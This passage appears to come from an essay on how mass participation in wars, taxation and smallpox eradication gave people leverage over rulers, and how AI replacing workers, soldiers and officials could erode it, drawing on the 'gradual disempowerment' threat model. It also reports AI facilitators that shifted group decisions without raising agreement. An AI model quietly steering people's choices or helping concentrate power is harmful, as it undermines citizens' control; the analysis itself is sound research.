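Alesina and colleagues cite a 2007 article by Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, who argue that after the French Revolution elites extended the vote to motivate conscripts. Some electoral laws explicitly linked the vote to military service. Italy's 1912 law gave the vote to all men over thirty, and even men in their twenties who could not read qualified if they had served in the army. Britain's 1918 act let men who had served in the war vote at nineteen and barred many conscientious objectors for five years. Canada in 1917 gave the vote to soldiers' wives, mothers and sisters and took it away from conscientious objectors and many immigrants from enemy countries. This was just before an election about conscription, so the government was also choosing voters likely to support it.

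Other groups were badly needed but gained much less. French women worked in arms factories during the First World War but did not win the vote until 1944. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet southern states kept most of them from voting until the 1960s. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a major war. Military need may have helped some groups whose claims were already being debated, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for winning the vote.

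Economists have offered other explanations for the spread of voting rights. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites made concessions because they feared revolution at home. The power to threaten revolution differs from the power of being needed, because unemployed people can revolt even if nobody needs their work. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico emphasize that a larger electorate gives politicians more reason to provide public services and less reason to hand out favours, so even some of the elite may gain from extending the vote.

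### Dictatorships that mobilized millions

The Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan are the most serious objection to the idea that being needed gives people influence. All three relied on millions of soldiers and workers, and none let them choose the government. Conscription without democracy was not unusual, since Mulligan and Shleifer find in *Conscription as Regulation* that democracy does not seem to affect whether a country uses the draft.

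These governments did offer benefits. Alesina and colleagues note that Nazi propaganda promised the "biggest welfare state in the world" after victory, and that Japan introduced rent controls, health insurance and public pensions as its army grew. Stalin let the Orthodox Church elect a patriarch again in 1943, after decades of persecution. But in Japan, political rights shrank during wartime. Almost all Japanese men had gained the vote in 1925, in peacetime, and the political parties dissolved themselves in 1940 under pressure for national unity during the war with China.

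The formula suggests why a dictator might concede so little. In the earlier example, with *p* at 0.5 and *s* at 80, the ruler's expected loss from refusal is 40. Suppose he spends 10 on a secret police force that reduces *p* to 0.1. His expected loss falls to 8, so he saves 32 by spending 10, and the most he will then concede is 8. The population has lost most of its leverage, even though he needs it as much as before.

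All three dictatorships had banned or taken over independent parties and unions, which made it hard for people to refuse together. They also punished individual refusal severely. German military courts had 48 soldiers executed in the First World War and at least 15,000 in the Second. Stalin's Order No. 227 of July 1942 sent men who retreated without permission to penal units and put other troops behind unreliable divisions to stop them from fleeing. Soviet citizens also had good reason to fight for a government many of them hated, because the German invaders were murdering and enslaving them. Their threat to withhold labour was weak because they would have been among the first to suffer from carrying it out.

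Inferring that *p* was low because people got no rights would be circular. The theory is testable only if we estimate *p* from something else, such as the freedom to organize or the penalties for desertion. On those measures, *p* was low in all three countries. The dictatorships are therefore consistent with a weaker version of the argument, in which being indispensable helps people who can already organize but also gives a ruler a motive to stop them from organizing.

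There is better evidence that mass war produced material benefits than that it produced rights. Both democracies and dictatorships offered benefits, and the tax increases are large and well documented. Voting rights expanded in some countries at war and shrank in others. Propaganda was common everywhere, and a government could use it whether or not it also gave people benefits or rights.

### What sustains democracy besides need

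British men and women kept their votes after the army went home in 1919, partly because abolishing a right requires the cooperation of legislators, whom voters can dismiss. Parties, unions and a free press also help people act together in the next dispute, which keeps *p* high after the original crisis. Levi's work suggests a further reason, that governments find it easier to rule people who think they are treated fairly. Many citizens and politicians also believe in democracy and would defend it without calculating what they gain.

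The history of the Weimar Republic, the democracy Germany set up after the First World War, suggests that these protections are weaker when people are easy to replace. In March 1920, right-wing soldiers seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. Workers went on general strike, senior civil servants refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, about six million Germans were unemployed. Union leaders decided against a general strike, partly because so many people could take the strikers' jobs. They also feared the army and the Nazi paramilitaries, and the left was bitterly divided. The unions had much the same legal rights as in 1920 but less leverage.

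Every modern democracy so far has needed its people. Americans kept their voting rights when the United States ended the draft in 1973, but their government still depended on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and police. If advanced AI could do that work, people would have much less leverage, and their rights would depend more on elections, courts and democratic beliefs.

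## Which crises a few people can settle

The dollar shortage of 2008, the ozone treaty and the world wars needed very different numbers of people. Comparing them suggests five conditions that let a small network settle a crisis.

### Five conditions

A response to a crisis can fail while people are deciding on it or carrying it out. To decide, a small group needs legal authority, and its members have to agree before the damage is done. To carry out the decision, they need control of the few places where the outcome is determined, a way to check that everyone is keeping their promises, and a plan that doesn't require millions of people to live differently.

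Each additional participant a plan needs is another chance for it to fail. Suppose a plan needs every participant, and each has a 95 percent chance of doing its part, independently of the others. With two participants the plan succeeds about 90 percent of the time, with ten about 60 percent, and with fifty only about 8 percent. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, since one government's decision to join often persuades others, and organizers can go back to those who refused. Many plans can also survive some refusals. But when every participant is essential, a plan is much easier to carry out with two than with fifty.

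Epstein, Pérez and colleagues (2014), in *Governing the invisible commons*, attribute the ozone treaty's success partly to the small number of major CFC producers, along with better science and the availability of substitutes. They think these factors may have worked only in combination with others, and warn against generalizing from one case.

A small group can decide faster and without outsiders if it already has the legal authority to act. Otherwise, officials must ask a legislature for new powers, as the Treasury did for the bank bailout, and legislators worry about their voters.

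How quickly a group must agree depends on the threat. Central bankers had days to agree after Lehman failed, and the ozone negotiators had years, though CFCs kept accumulating during the talks. Small groups usually agree more easily, but only if their interests are compatible. The central bankers of the early 1930s were few and still failed to cooperate.

People who distrust each other can make a deal if they can check that everyone is keeping it. A government that can't tell whether its rivals have closed their factories has a reason to keep its own open. If it can look at production and trade records, it can close its factories and reopen them later if the others cheat. Checking also lets the group see whether its plan is working.

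Daily conduct is hard to change because there is so much of it, and inspectors can't watch every kitchen. Scholars who study how governments carry out policies have reached similar conclusions. California State University, Northridge's *Implementation Issues for Programs and Standards* lists a small target group, uniform behaviour and modest behavioural change among the things that make a programme easier to carry out. Sabatier (1986), in *Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation*, describes how he and Daniel Mazmanian reduced a long list of legal, political and practical factors to six conditions. These lists concern ordinary government programmes, which can take years to work, so they are less informative about speed.

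| Case | Points of control | Legal authority | Agreement | Checking | Change in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar shortage, 2007–08 | The Fed and the central banks it lent to | In place for swap lines, missing for the bailout | Days or weeks | Central banks' own accounts | Almost none |
| Ozone, 1974–90 | A few large chemical firms and their governments | Governments had to create most of it | Sixteen years | Production and trade records | Small, because substitutes replaced CFCs |
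| Total war, 1939–45 | Millions of soldiers, workers and farmers | Broad wartime powers | Quick at the top | Easy for shells, hard for black markets | Enormous |

Wartime leaders had ample authority and could agree quickly among themselves, but they could not win without many contributors and much disruption. The number of contributors needed and the amount of disruption therefore do most to distinguish elite coordination from mass mobilization. The other three conditions affect whether a small group that could settle a crisis does so in time. The ozone negotiators had limited authority and agreed slowly, which gave public pressure more opportunity to influence the outcome.

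### Thirteen days in October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile bases in Cuba. The missiles could reach much of the continental United States, according to the *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*, and Soviet officials had repeatedly denied installing them. Two days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited the Oval Office and still did not admit that the missiles were there.

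Kennedy gathered a small group of senior officials, which became known as the ExCom. The Council on Foreign Relations lists a dozen members and notes that they often consulted outside experts. For nearly a week they debated in secret whether to bomb the missile sites, invade Cuba or blockade it. The heads of the armed forces wanted to attack. Their official historian, quoted in Time, writes that they had urged civilian leaders since March 1960 to remove Fidel Castro's government and thought this could be done without starting a general war. Kennedy chose a blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. He told congressional leaders on 22 October, shortly before announcing it on television. Some wanted an invasion, but he did not need their approval and went ahead with the blockade.

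On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a letter offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he sent a tougher letter that also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That same day a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *A Short History of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Robert offered a public promise not to invade and said the United States would also remove the Jupiters if the Soviets kept that part secret. Kennedy did not tell even the whole ExCom about the Jupiter offer. Radio Moscow announced the withdrawal on 28 October, and History Vault's *The 13 Days of the Cuban Missile Crisis* dates the removal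 of the Jupiters to April 1963.

All five conditions held reasonably well in the Cuban missile crisis. Two leaders, Kennedy and Khrushchev, commanded the blockade and the missiles, had the authority to make concessions, and agreed within two weeks. They could also check the result. Castro, whom Khrushchev had not consulted about the deal, refused to let United Nations inspectors into Cuba, so American planes and ships photographed the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet freighters. His refusal was an obstacle, but the deal did not depend on his cooperation because Soviet troops controlled the missiles.

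The settlement did not require the American or Soviet public to do anything new. American opinion mattered mainly because it limited what Kennedy could do openly. He had warned in September that he would not tolerate offensive missiles in Cuba, and congressional elections were due in November. He got around this limit by keeping secret his promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, partly because he feared looking weak at home.

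The two leaders had less control than these conditions suggest. Soviet officers in Cuba fired at Anderson's plane without Moscow's permission. On the same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and its captain reportedly considered using a nuclear torpedo. Either incident could have started a war that neither leader wanted. The five conditions make a settlement possible, but a crisis that meets them all can still end badly.

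### Smallpox and the search for every case

In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox. *Smallpox eradication*, an article from the campaign's last years, estimates that smallpox infected 10 to 15 million people in 44 countries that year. Smallpox was an unusually good target. One vaccination gave long-lasting protection, villagers could recognize the rash, and only people with a rash spread the disease. Each round of infection took 10 to 14 days, which gave health workers time to respond.

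The World Health Organization's smallpox eradication office in Geneva had ten people for most of the campaign, four of them secretaries. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980*, a chapter of WHO's official history, reports that WHO had at most 150 professional staff on smallpox in any year, and that they guided as many as 150,000 workers in more than 50 countries. WHO needed every government to take part, because one infected country could reinfect the rest, but it could not order any of them to and had only "moral suasion". A review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* calls eradication a "weakest link" good because it depends on every country in this way.

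The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population everywhere while building a system to find and contain outbreaks. WHO chose 80 percent because it thought a well-run programme could achieve it, and the figure had no epidemiological basis. William Foege and local staff in eastern Nigeria then found that smallpox was less contagious than many believed, and that limited measures around an outbreak could stop it (Healio, 2013). The National Library of Medicine reports that in Sierra Leone, which had the worst smallpox in the world, a 1968 trial of this approach ended the disease within nine months. Some people wanted to give up mass vaccination entirely, but Healio notes the counterargument that many countries had eliminated smallpox before 1967. Better vaccine and a simple two-pronged needle also reduced cases in places with weak programmes, according to *Lessons and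 Benefits*.

By the autumn of 1973 only Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal and Pakistan still had continuous transmission. Smallpox persisted in northern India despite high levels of vaccination, partly because health staff often suppressed reports of cases. WHO and Indian officials responded with a more elaborate method, which they tightened over the next two years until it worked like this:

1. A health worker visits each village on a scheduled day, shows people a photograph of a smallpox patient and asks whether they have seen a similar rash. From the autumn of 1974 workers in India went to every house.
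2. Anyone who reports a case receives a reward. In India it rose from 50 rupees at the start of 1974 to 1,000 in July 1975, when some labourers earned 10 rupees a day or less.
3. A separate team isolates the patient at home. It nails shut every door but one and hires four guards, two for each 12-hour shift, who vaccinate visitors and bring in food, water and firewood.
4. The team lists all the residents by name before vaccinating them, so that fewer can hide, and stays overnight to reach those who are away during the day.
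5. Other workers search for cases and vaccinate people within 8 to 10 kilometres, while investigators trace where the patient caught the disease.
6. A vaccinator stays in the village until 28 days (later 42) after the last patient fell ill. The team then searches the area once more before closing the case.

The first searches found far more smallpox than anyone had expected. *India and the Himalayan Area*, another chapter of the official history, records that the state of Uttar Pradesh reported 354 cases in the week before the October 1973 search, and that the search found 5,989. In Bihar, the count rose from 134 to 3,826. Even these counts were too low. Supervisors claimed that their workers had covered 90 percent of villages, but independent teams found that they had covered less than half. After later searches, inspectors visited 3 million households to check the work, and they ordered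 a new search wherever coverage was poor.

India recorded about 188,000 smallpox cases in 1974, partly because the searches had improved reporting, and 1,436 in 1975. The last person to catch the disease naturally was an unvaccinated hospital employee in Somalia in October 1977. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

A national search in India took about a hundred foreign and Indian advisers, 33,000 district health staff and more than 100,000 field workers, who covered 575,721 villages and 2,641 cities, according to the University of Michigan Library's *India Engages the Pandemic*. The public's contribution is harder to measure. *The Intensified Programme, 1967–1980* records who reported each outbreak. In India in 1974–75, house-to-house searches found 62 percent of outbreaks and members of the public reported 8 percent. In Somalia in 1977, the public reported 48 percent and searches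 found 37 percent, partly because the reward came first and young nomads went looking for cases. The Indian figure understates the public's role, because searchers found cases by asking villagers and schoolchildren.

Some American doctors working for WHO in South Asia intimidated local officials and used coercion to contain outbreaks, which caused resentment. Health workers kept quiet about the first rewards, hoping to collect the money themselves, until the programme offered separate rewards to the person who reported a case and the worker who investigated it.

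*Reassessing the Foundations of Smallpox Eradication* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) criticizes American official histories for crediting the campaign to "a handful of visionaries" who carried their ideas from country to country. The size of the Indian workforce supports this criticism. The WHO history says the most important reason for success was that an international organization existed, but D. A. Henderson, who ran the Geneva office, co-wrote it. Still, Henderson and his colleagues reject the idea that they directed something like a military campaign, and the office did things no village could do for itself, such as having vaccine tested and passing on what had worked elsewhere.

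WHO therefore could not end smallpox with only a few people, though it needed far fewer than a war does. Better methods had reduced the number of people who had to change their lives. India's searchers numbered about 120,000, or roughly one person in five thousand. In October 1973 only 1.3 percent of the towns and villages in Uttar Pradesh had new outbreaks, and the heaviest demands fell on those places. Everyone else had to answer a few questions and perhaps accept a vaccination.

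### Does every elite rest on the public?

Even when a few people settle a crisis, they depend on the cooperation of many others. Central bankers need people to accept dollars, Kennedy's blockade needed ships funded by taxpayers and sailors who followed orders, and the ozone treaty needed companies to obey the law. One could therefore argue that no crisis is ever settled by a few, and that elite coordination is mass cooperation that nobody notices.

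The premise is right, but the conclusion treats standing consent and active participation as the same thing. People give standing consent by continuing to do what they already do, such as using money or paying the usual taxes. They participate actively when they do something new that a crisis response requires, such as joining the army or letting a stranger search the house for smallpox. If people do nothing, active participation fails but standing consent continues, and ending that consent usually takes a deliberate effort by many people at once.

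Free riding defeats the organizers in Olson's example, but here it protects the officials. Olson's thousand households fail to build their flood wall because each leaves the work to the others. A thousand households that wanted to protest against the Fed by refusing dollars would also fail, because any household that refused alone couldn't buy groceries. In the leverage formula, the public's standing consent is worth an enormous amount, but the chance that people will withdraw it together is usually close to zero.

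The exceptions are cases where people gain by leaving first. Depositors can start a bank run without a union or a meeting because each wants to withdraw their money before it runs out. The crisis of 2007 and 2008 was largely a run of this kind by lenders and investors. People who expect high inflation can also abandon a currency without organizing. Central bankers therefore have to worry about standing consent in a way that Kennedy did not. However, people who run on a bank are usually trying to save their money, not to influence policy.

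The line between crises that a few people can settle and those that need mass cooperation can also move. For example, wage withholding meant that a tax that had needed workers' active participation now needed little more than their standing consent, and taxpayers lost an easy opportunity to refuse.

### Are we remembering only the successes?

We hear more about the crises small groups settled than about those they mishandled. If we infer the conditions for success only from the successes, we can't tell whether the failures met them too.

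In July 1914 a few dozen monarchs, ministers and generals could have kept the peace in Europe. They had the legal authority, and peace would have required nothing new from their populations. But they failed to agree in time, and each government had trouble telling whether its neighbours were mobilizing to defend themselves or to attack. This fits the view that a few people can settle a crisis only if they can also reach agreement and check what the others are doing. However, it is easy to find a missing condition after a failure, so a fair test would list crises and score them on these conditions before looking at how they ended.

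The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* cites Barrett's 2003 finding that most eradication campaigns had failed and only the one against smallpox had succeeded. The cattle disease rinderpest later became a second success. WHO's malaria programme was already in serious trouble when the intensified smallpox campaign began. Elizabeth DeSombre also presents the ozone treaty as an unusual case in the title of her 2000 article, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol: Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular*.

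Even the successes came close to failing. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) estimates that the benefits of eradication exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1, yet the campaign struggled to raise money. In January 1974 WHO had funds for only two or three more months of searches in India. Henderson covered the rest with $900,000 that WHO had set aside for China, which had just declined it. Had China accepted, eradication might have come later or not at all, and the same ten people in Geneva might now be remembered for promising too much.

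The people who settle a crisis also tend to write its history. Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* shaped how people remembered the missile crisis until historians could hear the ExCom tapes. Sheldon Stern, who studied the recordings, writes at History News Network that they show the memoir is unreliable. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes Khrushchev's memoirs as "self-serving". Because the Jupiter promise stayed secret for years, many people concluded that President Kennedy had won by standing firm, when he had also made a trade.

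A related complaint is that the experts who end a crisis may have helped cause it. Kennedy had backed a failed invasion of Cuba by exiles in 1961, and Khrushchev had sent the missiles in secret. The Fed helped supervise American banks while they built up the risks that made the panic possible, and in early 2007 Bernanke thought the subprime mortgage trouble would probably be contained. DuPont sold CFCs for decades and lobbied against limits on them. This pattern arises because people who control something important can usually do harm with it as well as good. Their record should include both, because counting only the rescue makes rule by a few look better than it is.

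Leaders who were partly to blame for these crises may still have been the only people who could end them. In October 1962, only Kennedy and Khrushchev could call off the confrontation over missiles in Cuba.

The smallpox experts handled the disease carelessly, though they had not created it. A secretary in Geneva opened packages of specimens at an ordinary desk in an open room, protected only by a yearly vaccination. Nobody in Geneva fell ill. But in 1978, ten months after the last natural case, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and fatally infected Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building. The WHO history attributes her infection to an air duct.

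## How AI could change the power that comes from mass participation

The world wars and India's smallpox searches needed very large numbers of people. If machines could do most of that work, governments could respond to similar crises with much less help from their people, who would then have less to withhold. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose most of their influence this way, even if no AI system ever rebels and nobody sets out to take power from them.

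### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Their argument about the state rests on four premises:

1. States have served their people partly because they needed them. Governments wanted taxes, soldiers and skilled workers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators needed police and officials who would obey.
2. AI can replace those people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex jobs. AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, which would leave them few jobs to move to.
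3. Refusal then costs the state little. A strike no longer stops the factories, and no soldier is there to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.
4. Formal rights may not hold on their own. Elections and courts could continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring them.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could easily stop this loss of influence once they noticed it. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human soldiers may lose a war. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of the profits on lobbying, so people who lose economic influence can lose political influence too.

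Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now, perhaps thanks to government payments, but have little say over what the economy produces or what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. They support most of these claims with reasoning and historical analogy, and offer few measurements.

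### What a cheaper substitute does to leverage

Under the leverage formula, a ruler concedes less when people become cheaper to replace. Suppose tax officials' work is worth 100 to a government, there is a 0.5 chance they jointly refuse to work, and replacing them would cost 60. The government will concede at most 0.5 × 60 = 30. If AI can do the job for 6, the government will concede at most 0.5 × 6 = 3.

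AI could improve for years without weakening the officials' leverage and then weaken it quickly. If a substitute for their work cost 500, the government would rather lose the work, worth 100, than buy the substitute, so it would concede up to 50. The same would be true if the substitute cost 150. Leverage starts to fall only when the substitute costs less than 100.

Workers can also lose leverage before they lose their jobs. Suppose a worker costs $200 a day and an AI system that does the same work costs $220. Her employer keeps her because she is cheaper. But if she and her colleagues went on strike, the employer could replace them for only an extra $20 a day each, so they could hardly win a raise of more than that.

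Automation can increase a state's capacity to respond to a crisis while reducing the population's leverage over that response. Suppose 10,000 workers make 1,000 shells a day, and a strike by half of them would reduce output by 500. The government then automates the factory, which now makes 5,000 shells a day with 200 technicians. The country can fight much harder, but the other 9,800 workers can no longer slow the war down by refusing to work.

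The 200 technicians are harder to replace than any of the old workers were. Arms production has moved from mass mobilization towards elite coordination.

### What oil states show

The world wars gave mixed support to the idea that states serve their people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues add the example of rentier states, which rely mainly on income such as oil revenue. A government with oil money has less reason to bargain with taxpayers, and it can use the money to keep soldiers and powerful families loyal. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly.

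Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that these countries might have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, some back to the nineteenth century, and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed their data in 2014 and found that oil hindered transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s, the decade when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies.

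If Andersen and Ross are right, control of the money matters as much as the amount. Oil began to protect rulers once they controlled the revenue themselves. The income from AI goes first to private companies, so a government would have to tax or own those companies to have similar control.

The example is also better evidence about political rights than about living standards. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is not plausible for Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments provide free schooling and health care. Venezuela also fits badly, because it was an oil-funded democracy for about four decades after 1958. The Gulf monarchies look more like cases of relative disempowerment, in which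 citizens live comfortably but have little political say.

Those monarchies do need workers, but they recruit many of them abroad. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners are the great majority of residents. The economy would stop without them, but they have few rights because the government can deport anyone who organizes a strike and employers can hire replacements overseas. This fits the leverage formula well, since the workers are valuable but cheap to replace and unlikely to stop work together.

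Norway is the most hopeful case. It was a well-established democracy when companies found its oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work, so it has never faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Are workers and soldiers becoming replaceable?

AI has not displaced workers on a large scale so far. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The title of their update begins with "No Widespread Displacement". Irwin and colleagues cite an earlier version as showing a 16 percent rise in unemployment, but that research measured employment in particular occupations. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a teacher lowers employment in programming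 without being unemployed.

A 19 percent gap is large for the people affected and consistent with companies using AI for tasks they once gave to beginners. But it applies to one age group in some occupations, and weak hiring in those industries could explain part of it. It is far from showing that a state could do without its workforce.

Good employment figures would not be very reassuring either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by simulations from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because the few that still need people become more valuable. Wages then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. The theory is hard to test in advance because it is compatible with both rising and falling wages. A more direct test would be whether strikes have become less costly to employers.

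Soldiers are also hard to replace. By common estimates, drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine by 2025, yet the Ukrainian army was still short of men. It needed them to hold trenches, evacuate the wounded, and launch and repair the drones. In April 2024 Ukraine lowered the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25. The government did not want to draft men under 25, so in February 2025 it began offering 18-to-24-year-olds one million hryvnias (about $24,000) to enlist for a year, along with subsidized mortgages and free university education. Russia has also paid large signing bonuses to volunteers.

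Both countries were therefore paying more for soldiers in a war full of drones, as one would expect if soldiers were still indispensable. The concessions were mostly money and benefits, and Russians gained no political rights from them. People also fly most of the drones in this war, so it is weak evidence about a war in which AI flies them. Onorato and colleagues' data on earlier armies are no better as evidence about such a war.

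There is less evidence about officials. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI because it is fast and cheap and, if they can control it, won't take bribes or disobey on principle. Citizens would welcome less bribery, but they have sometimes depended on officials' disobedience, as Germans did when officials refused to serve the leaders of the Kapp Putsch. An automated ministry might have kept working for anyone with access to its systems.

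### Taxes, customers and surveillance

Workers now have a hold over governments because they pay most of the taxes. Irwin and colleagues use a model by Korinek and another economist, Lee Lockwood, to show how this could change:

Maximum labour tax revenue as a share of GDP = (1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, so *α* is about 0.4. If *ε* is 1, the government can raise at most 37.5 percent of GDP by taxing work. If workers' share falls to 20 percent, the maximum is about 17 percent. If it falls to 5 percent, the maximum is just under 5 percent, and a tax revolt by workers would do little damage.

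People without wages would have some influence as consumers only if they had money from another source, such as the government. Companies now depend on household spending, which is about 70 percent of the American economy, but they could instead sell mainly to one another, to the state and to a few rich owners. A government can also run an economy for purposes other than selling things to households, as the Soviet Union did during the Second World War.

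AI could also make people less likely to refuse together. Surveillance used to take many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and roughly twice as many informants, in a country of about 16 million. Software that tracks faces, messages and payments could watch more people with a much smaller staff. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such surveillance might let a state predict and prevent unrest.

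In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. The study covers protests in one authoritarian country, so we cannot tell from it how well the same tools would work against a general strike.

Surveillance and automation reinforce each other. In the example of the tax officials, AI cut the cost of replacing them from 60 to 6. If surveillance also cuts the chance that they refuse together from 0.5 to 0.1, the most the government would concede falls from 30 to 0.6. Automated police would also remove the danger to rulers that their forces join the crowds, as the tsar's soldiers did in 1917, unless somebody had designed or hacked the machines to do so.

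### Would rights survive without need?

Many democracies have already stopped needing mass armies. France released its last conscripts in 2001 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011, decades after the United States ended its draft. All three stayed democratic even though their citizens had become less important as soldiers, and dozens of other countries became democracies during the same decades.

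Top income tax rates did fall in many of these countries as armies shrank, as Scheve and Stasavage's theory would predict, though governments had other reasons to cut taxes. A larger problem with the comparison is that the end of the draft made states need their people less only as soldiers, whereas advanced AI might make states need them less in every respect at once.

Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most of them neither work nor fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax. Yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers, so voting can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners also have younger allies who expect to grow old themselves and whose work the state needs. If nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position, those allies would have no leverage to use on their behalf.

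Another reply is that people would still own the AI. Shareholders already profit from companies whose operations they barely understand, and they can dismiss managers who stop serving them. A politician could also win elections by promising to divide the profits. This is a good reason to doubt that all humans would lose power to machines, since some owners would probably still profit. It is less reassuring for people who own no shares, because they would have about as little leverage over a state that answers to a few owners as over one that answers to AI systems.

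Governments could protect those people's incomes by taxing AI. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. At a rate of 10 percent, an AI company would owe ten cents on each dollar of usage billed to final consumers. Cloud computing companies would check the token counts. Each country would tax the AI used there, so countries without AI companies would also get revenue. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to do so.

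Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution can make the political problem worse. A government that pays most people's living expenses has leverage over them because it can threaten to stop. A payment that officials could not easily withhold from their critics would be safer. But that protection would depend on the courts, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could make the law too complex for citizens to use without help.

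None of this establishes that rights would fail. No modern state has yet been able to do without its people in all these roles, so there is no record of whether rights survive when one can. For early warning, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

### AI as a tool for large groups

AI might also make large groups more capable, which have always struggled to hear everyone, reach agreement and recruit members. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people study an issue and make recommendations, typically has 50 to 200 members. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that AI could make such discussions much larger, because adding a participant would require more computing but hardly any more staff. AI could translate, summarize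 thousands of comments and keep the discussion civil.

Part of this already works with fairly simple software. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that manages the queue of speakers in small video discussions and privately encourages quiet people to speak. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. In a Finnish experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform with no human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

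A more ambitious system, the Habermas Machine, drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Participants first write their opinions. One language model then drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system counts these predictions as votes in a simulated election and shows the winning statement to the group. The participants criticize it, and the system revises it in the same way.

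Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that groups were less divided afterwards. The system at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but it gave minorities too much weight after participants critiqued its statements.

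A later experiment, also from Google DeepMind, was less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues put 879 people into groups of three to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, participants privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, then divided it again. The first study, with 204 people, used three different AI facilitators. The second, with 675 people, compared two styles of AI facilitation with no facilitator.

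The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although the transcripts showed that participation was about as unequal as before. The facilitators also changed some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, and people reported more trust in the process under the same conditions.

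The groups had only five minutes to deliberate, and they had a reason to agree even without help, because groups that agreed more got more weight in the final donation. The analysis of the charities' shares was also exploratory. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a facilitator by how much people like it. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related concern that participants may have trusted the Habermas Machine because they misunderstood its designers' choices, such as how it ranks statements.

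AI can apparently improve political arguments without changing people's opinions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each argument an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither side's policy positions changed.

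AI can't provide the time or interest that people need to participate. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however fast the mediator is. AI may also discourage some people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, which found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it.

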